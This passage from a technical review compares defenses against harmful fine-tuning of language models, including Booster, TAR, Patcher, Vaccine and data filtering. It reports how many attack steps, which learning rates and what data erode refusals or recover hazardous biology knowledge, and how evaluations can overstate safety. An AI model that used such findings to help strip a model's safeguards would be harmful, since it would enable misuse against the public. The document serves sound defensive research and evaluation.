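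Tamirisa and colleagues wanted the attacker's loss to stay high and level throughout the attack. They did better with a loss that rewards entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its predictions evenly over every possible next token. If the predictions are still even after $k$ steps of attack, the attacker's loss must be high, at about 11.8 for Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Over 750 updates, entropy rose at all the simulated steps, not just the early ones.

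This protection extended well beyond the 64 simulated steps. In a 1,000-step attack with biology texts, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, which means the model gave the correct next token a probability of roughly 1 in 1,100. The same attack succeeded in under 20 steps on a model with a standard unlearning method. However, when the order of the training examples changed, TAR reliably kept the loss high for only about 500 steps. The attacked models also did poorly on unrelated questions, so the loss was high partly because the attack had ruined the models. Even before any attack, the TAR model answered 54.7% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 67.3% for the original model.

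#### A weaker result for refusals

For refusals, TAR uses a different loss, taken from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model to prefer one answer to another. The loss is meant to keep the model giving a refusal a higher probability than a harmful answer after each stretch of simulated attack. By the end of training, the model almost always did this throughout the 64 steps.

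Real attacks were still fairly successful. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model for ten passes over a different harmful dataset, which takes about 170 to 340 steps depending on the batch size. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama-3 model. The TAR model was also less safe before fine-tuning, when jailbreak prompts succeeded 31.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the original.

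The defender had almost completely solved the simulated problem, so the remaining weakness must come from differences between that problem and the real attacks, which were longer and used different data. The training loss may also have been too easy to minimize, since a model can be more likely to give a particular refusal than a particular harmful answer and still give a different harmful answer. Simulating more steps would address only the difference in length.

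### Patcher: one simulated attack for 1,000 updates

TAR discards its simulated attack after a single update. The defense in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, called Patcher, keeps it. Training alternates between two stages. In the attack stage, Patcher fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$, which the paper calls an attack vector. In the defense stage, it makes 1,000 updates that lower

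$$\alpha\, f(w + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\, f(w)$$

where $f$ is the alignment loss and $\alpha$ is 0.5 by default. The first term asks the model to refuse with the attack vector added to its weights, and the second asks it to refuse without. The model then goes through the next attack stage, for 15 rounds in all.

The one-step defense VAA has an objective of the same form, apart from how it groups the examples. VAA shifts the weights by one gradient step in the direction that damages refusals fastest, while Patcher shifts them to where 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning lead. Unlike Booster's objective, Patcher's has no term for harmful loss, but the Patcher-trained model's harmful loss still stayed higher under simulated attack than the undefended model's.

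Reusing the vector keeps the amount of computation practical. Fifteen rounds need 4,500 attack steps and 15,000 defense updates. Each attack step takes one gradient computation and each update takes two, one at $w + \delta$ and one at $w$, for a total of 34,500. That is 2.3 times as many as in ordinary safety training of the same length, which fits the measured times of 2.25 hours for the method and 1.00 hour for ordinary training. A fresh 300-step attack for every update would have taken about 300 hours at the same speed. A parallel version of Patcher runs the two stages at once on separate processors. It finishes in 1.55 hours and gives broadly similar protection, but uses more memory in total.

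A reused vector goes out of date as the model changes. When each vector was used for 200 updates, the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, was 8.8% after a real attack. It was 11.0% with 500 updates and 18.2% with 1,000. The Patcher paper describes this as a limited effect within a certain window, in line with its second proposition, but the default of 1,000 updates still lets through about twice as many harmful answers as refreshing every 200. If the total stays at 15,000 updates, refreshing every 500 instead of every 1,000 adds only about 13% to the number of gradient computations, so the shorter interval seems worthwhile.

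There is some direct evidence that training against old vectors helps with new ones. Each attack stage draws new harmful examples, yet the damage it did to the model's refusals grew more slowly from round to round. Higher values of the weight $\alpha$ lowered the ASR, but at $\alpha = 1$ the model could become incoherent. At high values, the alignment loss was much lower with the attack vector added than without it, so training had improved the attacked model but worsened the one to be released. A similar trade-off may explain why Booster becomes harmful when its simulated step is too long.

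### The comparison after 2,000 real steps

Patcher's designers compared five versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion weights. They attacked each with 2,000 steps of full-parameter fine-tuning, on data that were one-fifth harmful and otherwise math problems. The last three columns of the table give the ASR on AdvBench, in percent, for harmful examples from three different collections:

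| Defense | Simulated steps | Training time (hours) | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary safety training) | 0 | 1.00 | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| Vaccine | 1 | 1.33 | 72.6 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Booster | 1 | 3.32 | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 64 | 2.50 | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| Patcher | 300 | 2.25 | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

Neither one-step defense helped. Booster's scores differ from the undefended model's by no more than the variation between runs, and Vaccine's are higher. Patcher did far better when the attacker used BeaverTails, the dataset used in its own simulated attacks, and its advantage held when its designers varied the number of real steps but kept the dataset size fixed. But it lost most of its advantage when the attacker used Toxic-DPO data, and 71.4% of harmful requests still succeeded. On HEx-PHI, another set of requests, the same attack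 succeeded 57.3% of the time with Patcher and 71.1% without a defense. A 300-step simulation prepares the model for longer attacks with similar data, but much less for attacks with different data.

The distance the simulated attack moves the weights probably explains part of the gap between Booster and Patcher. Booster uses a step length of 0.02, chosen from several that were tried. With 1.5 billion weights and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the first step of the real attack could be up to about 0.39 long, and Booster's step is roughly a twentieth of that. Patcher simulates the same kind of steps as the real attack, but takes 300 of them where the attack takes 2,000. It therefore covers between 15% of the real distance, if all steps point the same way, and 39%, if their directions are random.

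#### How far to trust these numbers

The size of Patcher's lead depends heavily on which model grades the answers. The main results use only Qwen3-Max as the judge. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the ASR after the BeaverTails attack was 51.1% for the undefended model and 20.9% for Patcher. With four other language models as judges, the undefended model's ASR was between 13.5% and 21.6%, and Patcher's lead shrank from 30 points to between 3.3 and 5.7. Patcher still had the lowest ASR under every judge, but its leads under the other four are not much larger than the variation between its runs.

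They also asked a student to label a sample of answers. The student agreed that 74% to 81% of the answers Qwen3-Max had marked harmful were harmful, depending on the set of requests, and Qwen3-Max had marked 69% to 86% of those the student found harmful. Qwen3-Max is therefore a usable judge. But they did not check the other four judges this way, so it is hard to tell whether Qwen3-Max marked too many of the undefended model's answers as harmful or the others marked too few.

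The baseline models may also have been in poor condition. In a variant of the attack that used general instructions instead of math, the designers measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. After the attack, Patcher scored 41.9% and the undefended model 35.7%, but Booster scored 14.6%. A score below chance suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, and Booster's models did not behave that way on their customer tasks in the original study. Booster's poor results may therefore be due as much to this particular training run as to one-step simulation.

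Patcher's model also resisted attacks that involve no fine-tuning. An automated search for jailbreaking suffixes succeeded against it 15.0% of the time, compared with 53.5% for the undefended model. Patcher's designers take this as a sign that robustness to weight changes carries over to prompts. It could also mean that Patcher teaches firmer refusals, in which case some of its resistance to fine-tuning has little to do with how accurately it simulates the path of a fine-tuning attack.

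### Why the 64-step defense came last

TAR simulates many more steps than Booster or Vaccine, and its ASR of 91.2% was far above even the undefended model's. There are good reasons not to treat this result as strong evidence against longer simulations.

The rerun used different settings from the original refusal experiment. Tamirisa and colleagues weighted the tamper-resistance loss at 0.1 for refusals and 4.0 for hazardous biology. The rerun used 4.0 for refusals, 40 times the original weight. It also cut the batch size of the simulated attacks from 64 to 4, which makes their gradients much noisier.

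The TAR model had probably also had far less safety training. The designers started all five versions from a model that could follow instructions but had not learned to refuse. Training for the other defenses then included 15,000 updates on refusals, in batches of four, while TAR's included only 250 batches of the same size. That is about 60,000 examples for the others and 1,000 for TAR. TAR is meant to protect an existing safeguard, so unless the rerun installed one first, there was little to protect. The jailbreak tests, which involve no fine-tuning, also suggest that the TAR model was weakly safeguarded before the attack, which would help explain why it did badly afterward. A prompt containing examples of harmful answers worked on 40.5% of requests to the TAR model, compared with 12.0% for the undefended one.

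On Llama-3-8B, the designers ran out of memory, so they used the TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released. The ASR on AdvBench was 80.8% for TAR and 90.7% for the undefended model, and on HEx-PHI it was 76.2% and 91.3%. On BeaverTails, TAR did worse than the undefended model, at 64.8% against 48.3%. This result is modest, but very different from last place. The comparison is also imperfect, because the released model started from Meta's safety-trained version of Llama and the others did not. Patcher's ASR on AdvBench was 56.4%, so on this larger model it too let through more than half of the requests.

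Comparing whole defenses gives little evidence about the effect of simulation length, because the five versions in the table also differ in their losses, their amount of safety training, and how carefully they were tuned.

### Changing only the number of steps

Better evidence comes from experiments that keep one defense and vary the length of its simulated attack. MLAC, TAR and Patcher each have one:

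| Defense | Simulated steps compared | Steps in the real attack | Effect of a longer simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLAC | 0, 4 and 16 | Up to 1,000 | Near-complete protection at 16 |
| TAR | 8, 16, 32 and 64 | 1,000 | The attacker's loss stays higher, and for longer |
| Patcher | 50 to more than 300 | 2,000 | Weak at 50, much better at 300, little gain after that |

More steps helped in all three experiments, which differed in model size, objective and measure of success. Henderson and colleagues measured how well the attacked classifier did the blocked task. Tamirisa and colleagues tracked the attacker's loss on hazardous biology text, which may not match what the model would write. Only Patcher's experiment measured harmful answers from a language model, so it is the most relevant to defenses like Booster.

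The simulation could also be much shorter than the real attack. Patcher simulated 300 steps, 15% of the length of the attack it faced, and TAR simulated 64, about 6%. A short simulation can apparently work if it runs past the early steps at which the defender can easily satisfy the objective. For TAR, that range seems to have been the first few steps. It was longer for Patcher, since simulating 50 steps gave no robust defense.

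None of the three experiments simulated an attack of exactly one step. With zero steps, Patcher's attack vector is zero and its objective becomes ordinary safety training, which had an ASR of 56.0% on AdvBench. If 50 steps gave little protection, one step of the same size would almost certainly have given less. The same reasoning does not apply to Booster, which penalizes the fall in harmful loss and can work, at least against LoRA attacks, with a step too short to resemble an attack.

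A longer simulation recomputes the gradient more often and also moves the weights further. The Patcher paper reports how far its simulated attacks moved the weights, alongside the ASR, but does not separate the effect of distance from that of recomputing the gradient. A control could take the first gradient step of the simulated attack, stretch it to the length of the 300-step vector, and train against that. If this protected the model as well as the full 300-step attack does, defenders would need to match only the distance, without simulating a realistic path. If it failed, the curvature of the path would matter, as the theory of multi-step attacks suggests. Booster's failure with longer steps does not settle this, because training can reduce its penalty by making the released model worse.

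Patcher's first proposition does not explain the leveling-off after 300 steps. It assumes that attacker and defender have the same data, and its bound keeps improving until the simulated attack is as long as the real one. Patcher's designers suggest that different data send the two attacks in different directions, so that past some point the extra steps simulate a path the attacker will not take. Their second proposition suggests another possible cause, since the error from reusing an attack vector grows with both the length of the simulated attack and the number of updates. A vector from a longer simulation would therefore become inaccurate after fewer updates. Repeating the experiment with a fresh vector every 200 updates would show which explanation is right.

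### A learned attacker in place of more steps

A defender can also try to predict the result of an attack without running its steps. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) trains a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network, to produce the attack. The hypernetwork takes the model's internal activations on a harmful request as input and, in a single pass, outputs LoRA matrices that should make the model comply.

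The two networks then train in turn. First, the defender's weights stay fixed while the hypernetwork learns to make the attacked model prefer a harmful answer to a safe one. Then the hypernetwork stays fixed while the defender learns to prefer the safe answer despite the added matrices. The defender also trains on ordinary tasks with the matrices removed, to preserve its general ability. The hypernetwork keeps adapting to the defense, whereas a reused attack vector stays the same until the next round.

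This design does not need TAR's shortcut. A network generates the attack, so the defender can in principle compute exactly how the attack would change if the model changed. Sanyal and colleagues say that producing an attack is orders of magnitude faster than a single step of fine-tuning.

But it is unclear what length of real attack, if any, the hypernetwork represents. Nothing ensures that its output resembles the weight changes that thousands of gradient steps would produce. It also tailors the matrices to each request, while fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all requests. In that respect the simulated attack is stronger than a real one, as Vaccine's shifts are. In another respect it is weaker than a full-parameter attack, because it is limited to low-rank changes.

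Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion weights. They report harmful scores up to 78% lower than those of ordinary safety training, while scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 0.5%. Their 52 attacks include jailbreak prompts and manipulation of internal activations as well as changes to the weights, so the figures cover much more than fine-tuning. These results support the idea that a learned attacker makes a model more robust in general, but they are weak evidence that it can replace a long simulated attack.

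### Harm that shows only in sampled answers

Slow changes can also escape a one-step defense because of how evaluators generate the answers. Under greedy decoding, a model always outputs its most probable token. Deployed models usually sample instead, picking each token at random according to its probability. *The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding*, a 2026 paper on Booster, found that after an attack the defended model looks safe under greedy decoding but breaks down under sampling.

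The paper attributes this to probability gradually shifting from refusals to compliance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack lowers the probability that a model opens its reply with a refusal from 95% to 55%, and that the model otherwise opens by complying. Greedy decoding still produces a refusal after the attack, but sampling produces a compliant opening 45% of the time. Over 2,000 steps, the shift averages 0.02 percentage points per step, which would barely affect a penalty on a single step.

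The proposed remedy supervises this movement along the whole multi-step attack, and it consistently made sampled answers less harmful. However, it acts during fine-tuning rather than in the safety training beforehand, so only a provider who runs the fine-tuning can use it. It also follows the actual attack instead of simulating one. The results therefore support the claim that one step misses slow changes, but they do not show that a longer simulation before release would catch them.

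Given this finding, a low harmful score under greedy decoding may overstate how safe a one-step defense is in use. Booster did much worse in Patcher's tests than in its own. Patcher's tests used sampled answers, which could be one more reason for the gap, besides full-parameter fine-tuning and a possibly damaged model.

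## Experiments that lengthen the real attack

The most direct way to measure how long a defense lasts is to keep attacking the model and test it along the way. Zloczower and colleagues did this for six defenses on four models. In all 72 attacks on defended models, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, though in a few cases the increase was small. Smaller studies of learning rate and training time mostly agree with these results. One comparison suggests that doubling the learning rate damages Booster at least as much as doubling the number of steps.

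### Six defenses over 3,375 steps

The six defenses were Vaccine, VAA, SAM-based unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD, which teaches a model to answer harmful requests with unrelated text. Zloczower and colleagues applied each one to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B, and attacked the 24 resulting models at learning rates of $10^{-5}$, $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. Every attack was a LoRA run of 3,375 steps on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, with no harmless data mixed in. They saved 21 checkpoints per run, spaced more closely near the start. They also ran the same attacks on the original chat models for comparison.

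At each checkpoint, the model answered 1,000 harmful requests, and a judge graded every answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it was for the request. Harmfulness is the average grade, so a value of 0.5 doesn't mean half of the answers were harmful. Capability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests with 600 questions in total. Guessing would score at least about 0.25 on these tests.

Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average between release and the last checkpoint, with rises ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs it rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as in the undefended model, so the defenses usually did not delay the rise much.

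The defenses did worst on Llama-3.1. At the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended with a harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. The undefended model may well have leveled off by then, and if so, the similar final values could hide some difference earlier in the run. But any of the six defenses would have given almost no added protection against an attacker who trained to the end.

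The sum of the learning rates over all steps roughly measures how far each of these attacks can move the weights. The learning rate climbs to its peak over the first 337 steps and then declines, so it averages about half the peak. The sum is about 0.17 for the highest peak rate and 0.017 for the lowest. For the 2,000-step attack in the Booster paper, it is 0.02 if the rate stayed constant. The strongest new attack could therefore move the weights about eight times as far as that attack, and the weakest slightly less far. Harmfulness rose even in the weakest attacks, but they used 9,000 harmful examples, compared with 100 in the Booster paper's attack.

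The runs come close to varying only the length of the attack, an experiment missing from the original Booster study. But until the first pass through the data ends at step 1,125, each step also adds new examples. Only the later steps separate the effect of longer training from that of more data, and in most runs harmfulness had already risen by then.

The curves also can't show how well damage after one step predicts later damage. The learning rate is zero at the first step, so the first checkpoint is the released model, and the first ten steps together can move the weights less than a single full-size step would. An attacker planning a short run would raise the learning rate much sooner, so the early part of each curve makes the defenses look more durable than they are. A direct test of the single step would also require measuring how far one simulated step lowers each model's harmful loss,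 but Zloczower and colleagues graded written answers instead.

### Runs in which the attacker gained less

Four runs at the highest learning rate show how differently an attack can end:

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | Capability at release and at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 and 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 and 0.501 |
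| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 and 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 and 0.378 |

The first is a complete success for the attacker because the model became both more harmful and more capable. In the second, the model became very harmful but lost about seven points of capability, a loss many attackers would accept.

Attacking VAA on Qwen3 produces a less useful model for the attacker. By the end, the model did no better than guessing on the capability tests, and its answers were less harmful than at the peak. VAA lost capability on this model at all three learning rates. But an attacker who tested the model during training could stop near the peak, so the final score of 0.241 somewhat understates the risk.

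VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the general pattern. Its harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate throughout an attack that broke most of the other defenses. But the defended model was much less capable than the original even before the attack, scoring 0.425 against 0.664, so it fails the stability condition of Rosati and colleagues. It is also unclear why its answers stayed harmless. The capability tests only check which answer letter the model scores highest, so they would not show whether it was refusing or could no longer write a useful paragraph. Reading a sample of its answers to ordinary requests would help settle this.

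Zloczower and colleagues don't claim that a longer attack would break VAA on Zephyr. The run doesn't show what a fourth pass through the data would do.

Each run used a single random seed, and the three learning rates are different attacks rather than repetitions of the same one, so small differences between defenses mean little. Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, so the direction of the overall result is unlikely to be an accident of the seed. It might not hold for other kinds of harmful data, though, because all the harmful data came from one collection. The attack also had only one training objective. The judged answers came from greedy decoding, which can make an attacked model look safer than it is when it samples its answers.

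### Whether the one-step design predicts the erosion

The published figures do not show Booster and CTRAP eroding more than the other defenses, as they should have if simulating a single harmful step were the main weakness. On Llama-3.1, all six defenses ended within 0.012 of each other. SDD simulates no attack, yet its harmfulness also rose in all 12 of its runs. VAA does use a one-step perturbation and held on Zephyr, a weakened model, though its step goes up the alignment loss instead of down the harmful loss.

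The comparison is not very fair to Booster and CTRAP. For the other four defenses, Zloczower and colleagues tried several configurations and chose one based on its harmfulness and capability. For Booster and CTRAP, they used the last checkpoint saved before early stopping ended training, which may not have been the best one. They also adapted SAM-based unlearning from removing biology knowledge to refusing harmful requests, a task its designers never tried. On Zephyr, this version was more harmful at release than the other defended models.

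A bigger gap is that the study includes no defense that simulates a multi-step attack, such as TAR, MLAC or Patcher. It shows that one-step defenses fail under a long attack, as does a quite different kind of defense, but it can't show whether a longer simulation would have delayed that failure. The best evidence on that still comes from the experiments that vary the number of simulated steps within a single defense.

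CTRAP relies on continued harmful training to make the model collapse. A model that had collapsed into repeating one word would have a harmfulness score near zero, but CTRAP's models ended at 0.521 on Zephyr and at 0.515 or more on Llama-3.1, so the collapse did not happen in these runs. This is probably because CTRAP aligns the harmful direction with the direction of collapse at a single step, and the two diverge as the weights move, though no one measured the angle between them during the attack.

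### The attacker's learning rate and training time

The 72 runs did not include defenses such as RepNoise, which try to remove harmful information from the model's activations. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three versions of Llama-2-7B on data that were 10% harmful. One version had been trained with RepNoise, one with Vaccine and one with ordinary safety training only. They measured harmful loss and harmful score as the number of steps increased. The models started with different harmful losses, but in all three the loss fell and the harmful score rose. Both changes were slower in the two defended models. So this family of defenses also seems to delay the damage instead of preventing it.

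In another of their runs, the undefended model's harmful score rose steeply only in the last few hundred steps. A slightly shorter test would have made ordinary safety training look considerably better than it was.

Wang and colleagues also tested Booster, with an attack almost identical to the one its designers had used, except that the learning rate was $2 \times 10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-5}$. Both attacks trained Llama-2-7B for 2,000 steps on 1,000 examples of the sentiment task, 10% of them harmful. The harmful scores were:

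| Defense | Learning rate $10^{-5}$ (Booster study) | Learning rate $2 \times 10^{-5}$ (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 55.5 |
| Vaccine | 28.3 | 53.8 |
| Booster | 8.3 | 49.5 |

Booster's lead over the undefended model shrank from 25 points to 6. Doubling the learning rate lets the weights move about as far in 2,000 steps as they would in 4,000 at the old rate. In the Booster study's test with 4,000 steps and twice as many harmful examples, Booster scored 33.6, so the higher learning rate did more damage than the longer run. This is not a controlled experiment, because each group trained its own copy of Booster and one may have been weaker. Still, the gap is much larger than the run-to-run variation visible in the Booster study.

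On math problems, Booster did worse still. Its harmful score was 42.3, against 45.8 for the undefended model, 32.0 for RepNoise and 25.4 for Vaccine. With 20% harmful data, Booster was slightly worse than no defense (69.3 against 67.0). But Vaccine's low score depends on the test questions. On AdvBench requests, Vaccine scored 49.6 and the undefended model only 17.7.

The widest range of learning rates comes from Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*. Their method has almost the same name as AntiDote, the defense that trains against a learned attacker, but the two are unrelated. Antidote makes no attempt to resist the attack. It waits until fine-tuning is over and then sets to zero the weights that matter most for harmful answers. To motivate it, they first tested how existing defenses depend on the customer's settings. The table gives harmful scores for Llama-2-7B after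 20 passes over 5,000 examples, one-fifth of them harmful and the rest math problems, along with the undefended model's accuracy on the math:

| Learning rate | Undefended | Vaccine | RepNoise | Math accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | 52.8 | 46.5 | 52.5 | 4.3 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 70.3 | 66.0 | 70.1 | 14.0 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 80.1 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 23.1 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 77.8 | 80.6 | 80.2 | 21.9 |
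| $10^{-3}$ | 79.8 | 77.5 | 75.5 | 23.3 |

Vaccine leads the undefended model by about six points at the lowest learning rate and four at the next, but has essentially no lead from $10^{-5}$ up. RepNoise has no real lead until $10^{-3}$, where both defenses do slightly better than the undefended model, possibly by chance. None of the models was safe to begin with. At $10^{-7}$, more than half of the undefended model's answers were harmful, even though fine-tuning had barely changed it, judging by its math accuracy. The table is therefore better evidence that these copies of Vaccine and RepNoise were weak than that a high learning rate defeats a strong defense.

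At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, a single pass through the data gave harmful scores of 75.8 for Vaccine and 76.5 for the undefended model, and forty passes gave 80.4 and 78.7. Because the attack had already succeeded after one pass, these results are little help in judging whether longer training gradually erodes the defense. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues do report that harmful scores tended to grow with the number of passes at $10^{-5}$. In a test with the sentiment task at $10^{-4}$, 100 examples were enough to bring Vaccine's harmful score to 66.4, about level with the undefended model's 65.5. A small upload can apparently be as harmful as a large one if the learning rate is high.

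### Much shorter and much longer attacks

Some safeguards fail so quickly that the length of the attack hardly matters. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B, then fine-tuned the resulting models for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples. It measured the knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. The original model answered 70% correctly. The best-rated method, representation rerouting, lowered this to 26%, close to guessing, and the strongest attack brought it back to 66%. For every method that left the model generally useful, at least one attack raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

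For six of the eight methods, a single gradient step on 64 examples recovered more than 25 points, so a one-step test would have exposed them. This suggests that one-step tests have a modest use in rejecting defenses with little compute, since a model that fails after one step won't withstand a thousand. Passing the test is much weaker evidence about a defense than failing it, as the 72 runs show.

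The exception was TAR, the defense that simulates 64 steps. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score by more than 10 points, and the best attack of any kind reached 36%. But the TAR models could hardly hold a conversation, scoring 0.12 on a test of written answers where the original model scored 0.78. Che and colleagues therefore consider the models' resistance unremarkable. As with VAA on Zephyr, the model that resisted best on biology had lost much of its ability before the attack.

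The safeguard with the longest record of resisting fine-tuning filters the training data instead of simulating an attack. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about hazardous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their stricter filter dropped about 8% of the documents. They then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, whereas the best safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, quickly failed even under fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

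O'Brien and colleagues also compiled the lengths of the longest attacks in earlier studies of this kind of knowledge. The relearning tests of SAM-based unlearning ran for 15 steps and those by Che and colleagues for 16. Many claims of resistance in this area therefore rest on attacks several hundred times shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

The difference probably arises because unlearning and refusal training leave most of the underlying knowledge in the weights, so a few steps can be enough to recover it. A filtered model never had the knowledge, so the attacker must teach it from the beginning, and choosing a better direction for the first step doesn't reduce how much the model has to learn.

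That explanation also limits how far the result applies to refusals. A model does not need rare facts to comply with a harmful request, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harm. They tested this on two small models from another group, one of them trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. After about 1,200 steps of harmful fine-tuning, variants of the filtered model were only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered ones. Filtering therefore does not replace Booster or Vaccine, which are designed to preserve refusals.

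Even for knowledge, the protection is incomplete. The filtered models could use hazardous information when someone put it in the prompt, and no model in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such a prompt. The models were also fairly weak. The unfiltered model scored only about 43% on a version of WMDP-Bio that excludes questions a test-taker can guess from the answer options, so there was limited knowledge to withhold.

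### What a delay is worth

Defenders of these methods can reply that delaying an attack is worthwhile even if the attack eventually succeeds. Rosati and colleagues count such delay as weak resistance. Whether this reply works depends mainly on who controls the length of the attack.

A fine-tuning provider can refuse to go beyond the learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and the small uploads that Booster withstood in its designers' tests. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues object that customers need high learning rates and long training to get good results on their own tasks. Their results support only part of this. Math accuracy was poor at $10^{-6}$ but as good at $10^{-5}$ as at any higher rate. Accuracy was 25.8% after five passes through the data and 24.6% after forty. Limiting these customers to $10^{-5}$ and a few passes would have reduced their accuracy very little, if at all.

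But if the comparison between the two Booster tests is right, a provider who doubled the learning rate cap would lose most of the protection. The best rate also varies between tasks and models, and a provider with many customers will be under pressure to raise the cap for some of them. Such a provider should probably combine a one-step defense with a check of the model after fine-tuning, when it can also repair the model. For example, Panacea changes the fine-tuned weights to make harmful answers less likely, which cut the average harmful score from 40.3 to 19.1 in the math tests.

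Someone who has downloaded the weights faces no cap on the size of the attack. In its designers' tests on the sentiment task, Booster roughly doubled the attack size needed for the same damage, so this attacker would have to wait about twice as long. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more at very little extra cost. Their own 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Only one person needs the patience to finish the attack, because that person can then publish the altered model for everyone else. For a delay to matter here, it would have to make the attack thousands of times longer.

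The need for data could hinder attackers more than the need for compute. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to be even harder to assemble. Resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is therefore more valuable for hazardous knowledge than the compute required would suggest. The need for data does little to protect refusals, because large collections of harmful answers are already public for research. BeaverTails alone has about 330,000 entries, according to Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues.

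### Doubling the length of the attack

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers ran into the problem of attack length years earlier. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, after many published defenses had turned out not to work. They advise plotting the attack's success against the number of iterations until the curve levels off. If it hasn't leveled off, the result depends on when the tester stopped as well as on the defense. They also suggest repeating the attack with twice as many iterations. If it succeeds more often, the first run was too short. They remark that few realistic attackers could compute 100 iterations of gradient descent but not 1,000.

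Booster fails this kind of check in its published tests, because its harmful score was still rising quickly in the largest attack tested. The 72 runs are harder to judge. Their checkpoints are at steps 1,557 and 3,375, so the second comes after slightly more than twice as many steps as the first. But the learning rate falls throughout the second half of training, and judging by the sum of the learning rates, the steps after 1,557 can extend the attack's reach by only a little more than a third. A curve may therefore look flat at the end because the learning rate is falling. A proper check would start again from the released model and stretch the whole schedule over 6,750 steps. That check matters most for VAA on Zephyr, where the effect of a longer attack is still unknown.

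Two differences between images and weights complicate the check. An attacker can change an image only within a set limit, so attacks on common image datasets usually level off within 100 to 1,000 iterations. Fine-tuning has no such limit, and its results may never level off. Longer fine-tuning can also ruin the model and make its answers less harmful, as with VAA on Qwen3, so a lower score after doubling the attack's length isn't evidence of a good defense. The tester should compare the most harmful checkpoint from each run that still has acceptable capability, since an attacker would keep that one.

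A single doubling can also miss a defense that fails late. With the invented loss $B$, a tester who doubled from ten steps to twenty would see almost no change and might stop there, although most of the loss is gone by step 33. Doubling several times is safer. Going from 100 steps to more than 10,000 takes only seven doublings, and the last run uses about half of the total computation.

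## Attacks that differ in update method, settings or data

A real attack can defeat a defense without being longer than the attacks the defense's designers ran. In 2024, outside testers broke two published defenses with attacks of the original length, in some cases just by changing the order of the training examples. A real attacker can use a different update method, learning rate or dataset from the simulated attack, as well as a different length.

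Most of the evidence comes from TAR, which simulates 64 attack steps, and RepNoise, which simulates no attack. This evidence shows how much differences in update method, settings or data can matter, but not how much they matter for a one-step defense such as Booster.

### What a LoRA step leaves out

Huang and colleagues used LoRA both for Booster's safety training and for the attacks on it, so the simulated step moved only the LoRA matrices. To see what such a step leaves out, write a weight matrix as $W = W_0 + sBA$, where $W_0$ is frozen, $A$ and $B$ are the two thin matrices of rank $r$, and $s$ is a fixed scale. Let $G$ be the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to the whole matrix $W$. A full-parameter gradient step changes $W$ by $-\eta G$, but a gradient step on $A$ and $B$ changes it by approximately

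$$\Delta W \approx -\eta s^2 \left( G A^\top A + B B^\top G \right)$$

Multiplying $G$ by $A^\top A$ or $BB^\top$ keeps only the part of $G$ that lies in an $r$-dimensional space. LoRA usually starts with a random $A$ and with $B$ at zero, so at first only the term with $A^\top A$ contributes. If $G$ has 4,096 columns and $r = 32$, a random 32-dimensional space contains on average 32/4,096, or 0.8%, of the squared length of $G$, which is about 9% of its length.

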